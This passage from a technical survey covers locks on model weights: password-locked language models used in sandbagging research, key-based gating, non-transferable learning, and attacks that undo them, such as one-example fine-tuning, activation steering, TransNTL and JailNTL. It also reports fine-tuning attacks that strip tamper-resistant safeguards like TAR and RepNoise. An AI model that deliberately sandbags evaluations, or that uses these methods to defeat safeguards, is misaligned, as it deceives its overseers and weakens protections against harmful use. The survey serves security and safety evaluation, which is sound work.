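Sutton and colleagues correctly argue that deleting the detector wouldn't help a thief, who can't restore $b$ without knowing $a$. But in this simplest version $a$ is a single number, and the file contains both $r$ and $d$. Since $b = r + a \cdot d$, a thief who has found the column could try values of $a$ until the model starts to work. Sutton and colleagues recommend combining several detectors and disruptors and disguising the edits with small random values. Security then depends on how well the owner hides the edits, and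 hiding them is harder if the model is derived from a public one.

### Password-locked language models

With a language model, the key can be a string of text in the prompt. Most of the evidence on such locks comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They build models with a hidden ability and then try to bring it out without the key, as a thief would.

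In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained each model to give a strong model's answer if the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers from another source, such as GPT-4, with no password in the prompts.

| Task | Locked model | Model imitated without the password | Correct examples needed to restore most of the ability |
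|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Mathematics problems | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few, but performance stayed well below that with the password |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

512 examples were not much better than four, except on the exam questions. The exam answers were single letters, which give a model less information than a page of working and are easier to memorise. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often fell far short of what they could do with the password.

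The fine-tuning examples didn't have to cover everything that was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both code and mathematics, and fine-tuning it on either subject restored its ability in the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on the exam questions varied by subject. Fine-tuning on a subject that wasn't locked was not very effective.

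A thief who can recognise good answers but has none to train the model on can try reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and learns from the successful ones. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability on code and on explaining errors. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct attempts to reward. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random text, so an owner can block this approach by making the locked behaviour useless enough. But the thief often needs only one correct example, and can write it or get it from another model.

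Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether these locks were weak because researchers had added them to finished models. They used small networks that apply simple functions to strings of digits. Networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterward, but the total was still small.

### Retests on newer models

The result has held up on larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of the 2024 models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution brought Cedar above the level it reached with the password. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password added only 13, so some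 of that gain was probably new learning. The researchers also chose the point in each training run with the best test score, which inflates the results a little.

Training Cedar on one task usually restored others, but training Oak on other tasks did almost nothing to restore its hacking ability. Removing a narrow lock seems to require examples from the locked task itself, which is a small inconvenience for a thief who knows what the model is for.

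Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still treats fine-tuning on a few correct examples as a strong baseline for new methods.

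Le and colleagues also studied how the lock works inside the model. At a given layer, they took the difference between the model's average internal states with and without the password, which defines a direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state sat at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. When they edited the state to move it from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then jumped. Setting the position along this direction at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy difference between the locked and unlocked states across the eleven models, without changing any weights. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology.

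This method is less useful to someone who steals the model file than it sounds, because Le and colleagues measured the unlocked state with the password in the prompt. A version that never used the password recovered only about 28% on hazardous knowledge. The method still shows how little the training had changed, since the lock worked much like a switch and left the ability intact.

One kind of lock did resist these attacks, after Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking, a training method that pushes a model's internal states away from their usual values whenever the password is missing. Neither setting the coordinate nor fine-tuning then recovered more than 19%, and the model still worked almost perfectly with the password. But removing the added weights brought back the ordinary, breakable lock. Other training methods try to make a model resist repair in general, but attackers have had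 a lot of practice against those.

### Key-conditioned gating

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a key in the prompt with scrambling inside the model. It fine-tunes a language model to answer when the prompt has a key and to print a block marker when it doesn't. General questions, code and mathematics each have a separate key. A piece of software called a hook does the scrambling just before the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into scores for the next token.

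The hook multiplies this state by a matrix that reorders its entries, flips some of their signs and reflects the result. These steps are exactly reversible, so when the hook has the right key, it applies the inverse and the model answers normally. Otherwise, the output layer gets a scrambled state. The scrambling changes with every request, so a customer can't work it out by comparing answers.

Khan tested the lock on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 31 with the key and 1.25 million without it. Each kind of task had its own key, which unlocked it in at least 91% of cases, while a wrong key did so in at most 10%. Text generation was about 40% slower, and Llama's score on around 20 mathematics problems fell from 94% to 67% even with the key. That sample is too small to show much about how much accuracy customers would lose.

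This might protect an online service, but it does little against someone who steals the weights file. Changing the scrambling while keeping the weights fixed didn't change the answers an authorised user received. The scrambling and its inverse must therefore cancel out, so a thief who runs the weights without the hook gets the same unscrambled state. Khan acknowledges that the scheme depends on nobody being able to bypass the hook, which makes it similar to a licence check in the surrounding software. The file's only remaining protection is that the model was trained to print a block marker when there is no password. The 2024 experiments suggest that training on a few examples would remove this behaviour, though Khan doesn't test this.

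*Locket* (2025), another method for locking individual abilities of a language model, reduced DeepSeek-7B-Math's mathematics score from 0.40 to zero and left its other abilities nearly unchanged. Ordinary password training also reduced the score to zero, so this test doesn't show which lock is stronger.

### Hiding an ability and removing it

Password training lets the ability survive because it requires it to. The training program minimises the sum of two errors:

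$$L = L_{\text{with password}} + L_{\text{without password}}$$

The first term is small only if the weights contain everything the model needs to answer well. The second is small whenever the model answers badly without the password, so the easiest way to satisfy both is to keep the ability and learn when to use it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares four kinds of lock in three models with seven or eight billion weights, and all the locked models keep their accuracy when the prompt contains the right text. Fine-tuning only has to teach the model to ignore whether the password is missing. A single solved problem can be enough for this, although it can't teach a model to program.

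These locks are better described as hiding an ability than as removing it. In principle, an owner could easily remove the ability instead, so that fine-tuning had nothing to bring out, but the key could then no longer be a password.

Suppose an 8-gigabyte model file gives good answers when combined with a random 128-bit (16-byte) key. The key contains no knowledge of programming or biology, so all of that knowledge must be in the file. Encryption could hide it with a short key, but the encrypted weights wouldn't run. If the owner wants a file that runs as it is but lacks the ability, the key has to supply the ability.

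Take an owner who has fine-tuned a public model with weights $W_{\text{public}}$ on private data. The finished weights are

$$W = W_{\text{public}} + \Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ contains everything the owner added. If the owner stores only $W_{\text{public}}$ in the file and treats $\Delta W$ as the key, a file thief gets a model that anyone can download. The lock meets the black-box baseline by construction, and no amount of clever fine-tuning will find the owner's work in the file, because it isn't there.

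Such a key may be as large as the model, although an owner could probably compress it. Making it small is risky. The passport's scale factors are also a removed part of the model, and 1,000 images were enough to replace most of what they contributed. As with NNSplitter's 275 weights, the protection depends on how hard the missing values are to replace. Replacing $\Delta W$ could be very hard if it reflects years of private medical records, but a thief can do without it if it reflects a few thousand examples that another model could write.

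A large key also has the same weakness as an encrypted file. The customer's machine needs $\Delta W$ in every layer for every token, so anyone who holds the device can copy it from ordinary memory.

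## Non-transferable learning

Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on one kind of data, the source domain, and badly on another, the target domain, although both may contain the same classes. A network that has learned to read handwritten digits can often read photographed house numbers too, though less well. Non-transferable learning aims to reduce this kind of transfer, which most researchers want to increase. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and gave the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

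This restriction has no key, because the model's answers depend only on what the data look like. The owner can add one by using images with a secret patch as the source domain and the same images without the patch as the target domain. The patch is then the key. M-LOCK's certificate works in much the same way, but non-transferable learning is also meant to change how the network represents the two sets of images internally, which should make the lock harder to undo. Early tests seemed to support this, but later attacks have largely refuted it.

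### Rewarding errors on the target

Most of the methods are variants of one objective, according to Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey and benchmark of the field:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{source loss } L_s} \;-\; \lambda \, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{target loss } L_t}$$

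Here $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's answer to an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the source and target data, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them, and $\ell$ measures how far an answer is from the correct label. The owner chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much failure on the target counts relative to success on the source. Ordinary training uses only the first term. Because the second term is subtracted, training can also lower the total by making the network worse on the target.

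The loss on the target, however, has no upper limit. A common choice for $\ell$ is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that guesses among ten classes has $p = 0.1$ and a loss of 2.3. If $p$ falls to $10^{-10}$, the loss is 23, and at $10^{-20}$ it is 46. The network is useless on the target long before that, but training can keep lowering the total by making it increasingly confident in wrong answers. These reductions can easily outweigh any improvement in the source loss, which may have only a few tenths left to fall. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the second term, so that further errors on the target no longer lower the total once the cap is reached.

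Later methods avoid the problem by giving the network a wrong answer to learn. Training then minimises both terms, and the second can settle at a lowest possible value. DSO labels a target image of class $y$ as class $y+1$. SOPHON uses either a reversed label, which favours every class except the right one, or equal probabilities for all classes. It also simulates a thief's fine-tuning during training. H-NTL first separates an image's content from its style, such as colouring and sharpness, and trains the network to answer from the style alone for target images. Hong and colleagues report that methods that learn a wrong label converge better than those that maximise an error.

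The choice of wrong label also matters for security. A thief may be able to shift DSO's labels back, as with M-LOCK's shifted digits, but a model that gives every class equal probability has no such simple shift to reverse.

### Pushing the features apart

Training a network only to give wrong answers in the target domain is weak protection. Most of an image network is a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small classifier at the end turns those numbers into an answer. Training on the objective above could change only the classifier, so that the extractor still produces similar numbers for a cat in the target domain and a cat in the source domain. Wang and colleagues point out that a thief could then restore accuracy in the target domain by fine-tuning the classifier on a few labelled images.

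They therefore add a term for the distance between the two sets of features, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(z_s,z_s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_t,z_t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_s,z_t)], \qquad k(z,z') = e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}$$

The features of two random source images are $z_s$ and $z_s'$, and those of two random target images are $z_t$ and $z_t'$. The function $k$ is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, so MMD is large when images have features similar to others in their own domain but different from those in the other domain. If all source images have the same features, all target images have the same features, and the distance between the two points is $d$, then MMD is $2 - 2e^{-d^2}$. This is 0 when the points coincide, 1.26 at a distance of 1 and 1.96 at a distance of 2, after which it barely increases.

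With the settings from the original experiments, the complete objective is

$$L = L_s - \min(1,\; 0.1 \cdot L_t \cdot D), \qquad D = \min(1,\; 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{MMD}).$$

Because $L_t$ and $D$ multiply each other, errors on the target lower the total only if the features differ as well.

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, who adapted the method to language, add a small classifier that learns to tell from the features which domain a text came from. Training lowers this classifier's error, so again there is something to minimise. They justify pushing the domains apart with a theorem from the study of transfer:

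$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{divergence between domains} + C,$$

where $C$ is treated as a constant. A larger divergence raises the ceiling on the target error. But a high ceiling only permits a large error and does not force one, as Zeng and Lu recognise when they leave the matter to experiment. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a thief couldn't bring the two domains back together.

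### Known and invented targets

The simplest version, target-specified learning, requires examples of the data on which the model should fail. An owner who doesn't know what a thief will use the model for needs the other version, source-only learning, which invents a target domain. Wang and colleagues do this in several steps:

1. Train a generator, which turns random numbers and a class label into an image, alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones.
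2. Train the generator further, so that its images move away from the source domain up to a set distance in MMD, while the second network can still recognise their class.
3. Repeat this for five distances. At each distance, freeze different parts of the generator to push the images in four different directions.
4. Use the resulting images as the target domain.

H-NTL takes the simpler approach of heavily blurring, sharpening or recolouring the source images. CUTI-domain mixes the style of one domain with the content of another, and trains the network to fail on these mixtures too. In all these cases, the owner hopes that a network trained to fail on invented data will also fail on real data it was not trained on.

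### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues ran many of their tests on five collections of digits, including MNIST and MNIST-M, which puts the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M read plain MNIST digits with 97.0% accuracy. Source-only learning reduced this to 14.7% without using any MNIST images, and accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%. When training used MNIST images as the target, accuracy on them was 11.7%, hardly better than guessing.

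Source-only learning, which generates its own target data, didn't always work so well. An ordinary network trained on SYN-D, a set of synthetic digits, classified MNIST digits with 60.4% accuracy. Source-only learning reduced this only to 39.2%, while the target-specified version reduced it to 10.7%. The generator evidently produced nothing close enough to MNIST's plain handwritten digits.

For the lock, the patch is a faint grid over the whole image. Every pixel in an even-numbered row or column gets a fixed amount $v$ added to its red value. Wang and colleagues use 20 for the plainest digits, 80 for more complicated images and 100 for VisDA, a collection of objects in 12 classes. The source domain consists of images with this patch. The target domain combines the unpatched originals with generated images, with and without the patch. The network should therefore fail on other kinds of images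 even when they carry the patch, which would stop a customer, or someone with a leaked key, from using the model for other purposes.

| Training images | Accuracy with the patch | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| USPS (digits from envelopes) | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.9% | 9.2% |
| MNIST-M | 90.6% | 25.6% |
| SYN-D | 95.8% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 11.5% |
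| STL-10 | 85.0% | 12.1% |
| VisDA training set | 93.2% | 20.9% |

The patch unlocked some data it shouldn't have. The MNIST-M network read patched MNIST digits with 42.7% accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network classified patched images from STL-10, a similar dataset, with 42.3% accuracy.

The patch is a very weak key. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't try to make it hard to forge and leave that to future work. A thief who knows the rule, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, has to try at most 255 values of $v$. An owner could use a more complicated patch, so it matters more whether a thief can do without one.

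Early evidence suggested that non-transferable learning could withstand attempts to remove it. Wang and colleagues tried six methods of removing watermarks, four of which fine-tuned the network on 30% of its training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the images where the network was supposed to fail was 14.8% before the attacks and between 12.9% and 15.0% after them. But the experiment tested a version for proving ownership, in which the patch makes the network fail. It didn't test the lock, in which the network needs the patch to work. The attacks were also general watermark removal methods that didn't exploit anything specific to non-transferable learning.

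### TransNTL

*Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) revealed a weakness by adding a little noise to source images. An ordinary network becomes less confident as the noise increases, whereas a network trained with the non-transferable objective becomes more confident and tends to put the noisy images in the same class as nearly everything from the target domain. The failure on the target domain had spread to images that differed only slightly from the source.

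They attribute this to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. On source data, small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, so the network performs well only in a narrow region. On target data, the loss hardly changes over a wide region. Wide regions tend to go with behaviour that carries over to new data, which in this case was the network's failure.

This gives a thief a substitute for the target data. TransNTL, the resulting attack, takes a small set of labelled source images, distorts them with noise or blur, and trains the network to treat each distorted image $p(x)$ as it treats the clean original $x$:

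$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{sd}} \, \max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(p(x)), f_\theta(x))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In the second, KL measures the difference between the network's two answers, and the maximum picks the kind of distortion that currently makes this difference largest. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{sd}}$ balances the two terms. The attack also looks for weights in a wider region of low loss by keeping the loss low after a small unfavourable change to them.

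In the main experiments, the thief had 10% of the source data and none of the target data. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, an ordinary network classifies target images with 68.5% accuracy. The original method cut this to 10.1%, and TransNTL restored it to 49.7%. TransNTL also raised the accuracy of a CUTI-domain network from 9.9% to 62.3%. Fine-tuning on the same images without the distortions had no effect on either network. The lock had again hidden the ability rather than removed it. A network that recognises cats in CIFAR-10 already contains most of what it needs to recognise them in STL-10.

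Against the patch lock, TransNTL raised accuracy on unauthorised data from 17.1% to 45.8% for a VisDA network trained with the original method, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary network. The original method resisted better on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.0%, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary network. However, the thief in this test starts with some patched images and could study the patch. The result therefore matters more to an owner who wants to stop paying customers from using a model on the wrong data than to one who fears that someone without the key will steal the file.

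Hong and colleagues also tried defending against the attack by including the distorted source images in the original training, so that the network learns to handle them properly from the start. With this defence, a CUTI-domain network's accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.0% under TransNTL. On VisDA, accuracy still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 34.0% for an ordinary network. The results are encouraging for one pair of datasets, but the defence repairs the specific weakness that the attack exploits, and a thief could look for another.

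### Disguising the data

A thief can also change the images instead of the network. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents JailNTL, an attack that trains a separate network to make target images look like source images. This network improves by trying to fool a second network, which is trained to detect the disguised images. A third network converts each disguised image back, and any difference from the original counts as an error, so the disguise can't erase what the image shows. JailNTL also adjusts the disguise until the locked model's confidence and its mix of answers resemble those for real source images. The thief needs only the locked model's scores for each class, some unlabelled target images and 1% of the source data.

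JailNTL raised accuracy on STL-10 from 9.8% to 61.4% for the original method, and from 9.0% to 64.7% for CUTI-domain. Disguising the images without any guidance from the locked model already gave 59.6% and 64.0%, so nearly all the gain came from comparing two sets of images. Accuracy was lower on other pairs, reaching 39.8% for CIFAR-10 images disguised as STL-10 with the original method and only 21.7% for VisDA's second set.

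Xiang and colleagues also ran TransNTL with 1% of the source data. This still brought the CUTI-domain network to 60.3% accuracy on STL-10, but brought the network trained with the original method to only 27.2%. Some of these networks can therefore recover with far less than a tenth of the source data, well below the 30% allowed in the early tests.

The experiments used natural pairs of domains rather than patched images, but the analogy to a key is close. A disguise that makes an unmarked image look marked is a forged key, and a faint grid should be easier to imitate than the overall look of another dataset.

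*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a thief with no real images could copy a locked network using artificial ones. A generator produces images on which the original and the copy disagree, and the copy learns to match the original's answers. Non-transferable learning disrupts this at first, because the generator drifts towards the target domain and the copy mostly learns the original's failures there. But a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image flips the locked network's answer much more easily in the source domain than in the target domain. The attack tests each artificial image in this way and learns only from the fragile ones, which consistently improved the copy's accuracy on source data. This doesn't unlock the target domain, but it shows that the weights reveal something about which inputs the owner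 has authorised, a problem if that is supposed to be the secret.

### NTLBench

The survey by Hong and colleagues includes NTLBench, which runs the same tests on five methods: the original non-transferable learning method, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. It covers nine groups of datasets and fifteen attacks, of which five fine-tune the network on source data, four fine-tune it on labelled target data, and six adapt it to unlabelled target images. The published attack results all come from one small network, VGG-13, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with 10% of the training set available to the attacker.

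Before any attack, the methods worked well on simple images but often damaged the model on harder ones. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of pictures in many classes, an ordinary network scored 45.6% on source data. The score fell to 33.3% with H-NTL, 7.6% with the original method and 0.8% with CUPI-domain, which left the model useless even to paying customers.

The table gives the accuracy on target data after the most successful attack of each kind. An ordinary network scored 65.7% on this data.

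| Method | Before attack | Attack with source data | Attack with labelled target data | Attack with unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

TransNTL was the most effective source-data attack against every method, while ordinary fine-tuning on source data achieved little except against SOPHON. TransNTL recovered the least performance against the original method. That method is the only one of the five with a loss term that explicitly pushes the features of the two domains apart, which may well make recovery harder, although the methods differ in other ways too.

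For a thief who has the model file, the attacks that use target data matter most. When the key is a patch, the target domain is ordinary images without the patch, which anyone can collect. Fine-tuning on labelled target data damaged the CUTI-domain network so badly that it scored only 15.9% on target data and 13.3% on source data, so the low target score is not good evidence that the method resists theft. A thief with labels can ignore them and use the best attack for unlabelled images, which reached 63.8%. Using the better of the labelled and unlabelled attacks, a thief with labelled images got at least 52.8% against every method.

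The unlabelled attacks come from research on adapting a finished model to new data when the original data are no longer available. These methods typically filter the model's own predictions and use them as labels for further training. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2021 that such methods would fail against non-transferable learning. Some did, and two of the six reduced the original and CUTI-domain networks to chance accuracy on both domains. PLUE, however, raised the original method's accuracy from 9.9% to 52.8%. A thief wouldn't know in advance which attack to choose, but could try all six and check the results on a handful of labelled images.

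SOPHON's scores are the most surprising, because it was the only one of the five that its designers had tested against fine-tuning on target data. In NTLBench it started with the weakest lock and the lowest source accuracy, 69.5% compared with 88.2% for an ordinary network. Fine-tuning all its weights on labelled target images then gave 72.9%, the highest figure in the table. However, SOPHON's designers meant it for tasks with different classes from the source, while NTLBench tested it on two datasets with the same classes. Hong and colleagues also note that it needs a very large amount of training and may still not withstand kinds of fine-tuning that it didn't encounter during training.

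Measuring how much the locked weights help a thief with labelled data also requires the black-box baseline, which here is a fresh network trained on the same 10%.

### Language and vision-language models

Zeng and Lu built a version for BERT with an explicit key. They imagined a service where ordinary users can query the model on some kinds of text and paying members can query it on all kinds. Their method needs target texts but no labels for them. After training, the model's error on the source domain was on average about 1% higher than an ordinary model's, and the measured distance between the domains was about ten times as large.

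The key comes in two forms. One is a random string of words placed in front of the text. Training pulls the features of target texts with this prefix towards those of source texts and pushes target texts without it away:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMD}}' = \alpha \cdot d(\text{target with key},\, \text{source}) - \min\big(c,\; d(\text{source},\, \text{target})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in MMD, $\alpha$ weights the first distance and $c$ caps the reward for the second. The other form is an adapter, a small network that changes the numbers representing each input word so that the rest of the model processes a target text as it would a source text. An owner can store the adapter separately so that it isn't in the stolen file. However, the JailNTL attack also disguises target data as source data, which suggests that a thief could train a replacement adapter.

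The prefix is a password, and the password-locked models of 2024 are a bad precedent. Zeng and Lu also separate the features, which the 2024 training did not explicitly do. But according to the survey by Hong and colleagues, Zeng and Lu's paper reports no attacks with either source or target data. BERT sorts texts into a few classes, so even a robust result would be weak evidence about a model that generates text.

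Work on models that handle both images and text has a similar gap. IP-CLIP blocks unauthorised domains with a small prompt module on top of an unchanged vision-language model. *SIF* (2026), a study of fingerprints for such models, notes that IP-CLIP doesn't account for changes by later users. Someone with the files could presumably remove the module and use the model without it.

*Authority Backdoor* (2026) proposes a stronger version of the patch lock, in which a network works only when its input carries a trigger such as a hardware fingerprint. It adds certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee intended to stop a thief from removing the lock, even with an attack adapted to it. A guarantee is the right kind of evidence to offer after TransNTL, which broke locks that had passed every earlier test. How much protection it provides depends on what the certificate covers. Such guarantees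 generally hold for changes up to a stated size, but a thief who fine-tunes a stolen network can change the weights by any amount.

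## Training that resists fine-tuning

A thief can undo many of the locks described so far by fine-tuning the stolen model, so an owner might try to train the model so that fine-tuning works badly on it. This training is meant only to stop a thief from teaching the model anything new. It doesn't lock what the model can already do, so someone who steals a translation model can still use it to translate.

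The training could still strengthen a lock. Fine-tuning on a single correct example is sometimes enough to unlock a password-locked model. If the owner could make the model resist that particular kind of fine-tuning, the thief would keep getting bad answers.

Most of the research aims instead to let companies publish a model's weights without letting people retrain the model for harmful tasks. But the attacker is much the same, because in both cases they have the whole file and can change any number in it.

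### Simulating the thief

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, set themselves two aims. The protected network should stay accurate on its original task, and fine-tuning it for a restricted task should cost at least as much as training a new network from scratch. They combine the two in one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L_A(\phi(\theta))\big] \;+\; \mu\, L_S(\theta)$$

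Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $\phi$ a fine-tuning procedure from a collection $\Phi$, and $\phi(\theta)$ the weights after fine-tuning. $L_A$ is the error on the restricted task, $L_S$ is the error on the original one, and $\mu$ balances them. If $\phi$ leaves the weights unchanged, the objective reduces to non-transferable learning.

No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so the training program has to act it out:

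1. Copy the network, and pick a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and a batch size (the number of images behind each adjustment) at random.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the restricted task for 50 adjustments.
3. Measure the copy's error on other restricted images after each adjustment, and add up the errors.
4. Change the original weights in the direction that makes this total worse for the thief.
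5. Train the original weights briefly on the ordinary task to repair the damage.
6. Repeat all this 800 times.

As a shortcut in step 4, SOPHON works out which change would make the fine-tuned copy perform worse and applies that change to the original. An exact method would have to calculate how a small change in the original weights carries through all 50 adjustments, which would take a great deal of computation.

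The usual measure of error can make training break down here too, so Deng and colleagues train the network toward one of the two wrong targets from the previous section instead. The reversed label blocks only one task, so a network could become hard to retrain to guess people's race from photographs but stay easy to retrain for other questions about the same faces. The equal-probabilities target needs no labels and blocks every way of classifying those images.

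In their main test, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, an image network with 54 million weights, on ten easy classes of photographs and restricted its use on CIFAR-10. Protection lowered its accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 weight updates, and its accuracy there ended at 15.2% or less. A new network trained for the same time reached 62.7%. The unprotected original and a network trained with ordinary non-transferable learning both reached about 85%, so ordinary non-transferable learning offered no resistance to fine-tuning.

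SOPHON also worked on a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. After 20 epochs on photographs of faces, the protected model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a new model.

These results depend heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The main test used Momentum. Optimisers that adapt the size of each step did better. When Deng and colleagues ran them for another 30 epochs, the protected network reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. That is 10 to 13 percentage points better than training from scratch, but they estimate that it took about ten times the effort.

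The simulation also used Adam as its optimiser, so the thief's choice of optimiser wasn't new to the defence. The simulated thief stopped after 50 adjustments, while the real one made about 12,500, which is still a small amount of training for a network of this size. The longer runs also fit the results of NTLBench, where fine-tuning on labelled target images defeated SOPHON outright.

### Removing weights

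In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) set many of a network's weights to zero to reduce its capacity to learn the target task. In a small trial, they trained ResNet-18 on digits from envelopes and pruned its smallest weights. Heavy pruning made the network a worse starting point for other tasks, but mild pruning sometimes made it a better one.

Crude deletion also badly damaged accuracy on the original task, so the full method chooses which weights to delete more carefully. It keeps two versions of the weights, adjusting one to lower the training loss and the other to have more zeros. A penalty pulls the two together until the network has as many zeros as the owner wants.

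The loss rewards errors on the target task and also penalises the following ratio, calculated from the network's internal features for target images:

$$\frac{\text{distance between the averages of different classes}}{\text{spread within each class}}$$

Lowering the ratio blurs the classes together, so a thief can't simply relabel the network's wrong answers.

Ding and colleagues also propose a sensible way to measure the result. They fine-tune the network with various amounts of target data, plot accuracy against the logarithm of the amount, and draw the same curve for a network trained from scratch. The area between the curves is positive if the pretrained weights helped and negative if they hurt. Their training method averaged −0.54.

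This effectively compares the stolen weights with the black-box baseline across many data budgets at once. The total can be negative even if the stolen weights help at some amounts of data.

### Retests on language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces TAR, a training method for language models. TAR first makes the model forget dangerous knowledge by pushing its internal states towards random directions whenever it processes dangerous text. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks, much as SOPHON does, to make the forgetting last.

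The original tests of TAR were unusually broad. The biosecurity tests covered 26 attackers with different optimisers, learning rates, data and batch sizes, and most attackers made 500 adjustments. TAR withstood a wide range of them, but *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* already reports mixed results against some learning rates not simulated in training and against methods that train only a small set of weights.

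Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the attacks on the published TAR model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. Changing the seed, which alters details such as the order of the examples, could by itself make the defence fail.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, a related defence. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original test always presented the examples in the same order, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the result using that order. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

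Other small changes could also alter the results drastically. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR with a learning rate that rose over the first 100 steps and then fell, and in one attack they used ordinary biology texts on which TAR's training was meant to preserve the model's performance. They also switched to a different training program and reworded the test prompts.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for effective attacks more systematically in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 language models, including versions of Llama-3-8B with TAR or one of four other defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack.

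That result is slightly weaker evidence against TAR than it seems, because the benchmark measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues note that TAR's designers had claimed only a marginal effect on refusals. Removing refusals is also easier than restoring missing knowledge, because a model that refuses can already write the answer.

One of the other four defences was circuit-breaking, which had made one password lock resist fine-tuning. TamperBench didn't test that lock, but its results make confidence in circuit-breaking hard to justify without a similar search.

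According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred in outside tests. The gap has a general cause. Training against simulated attacks raises the thief's average error over the collection $\Phi$, but a thief can choose the best procedure available:

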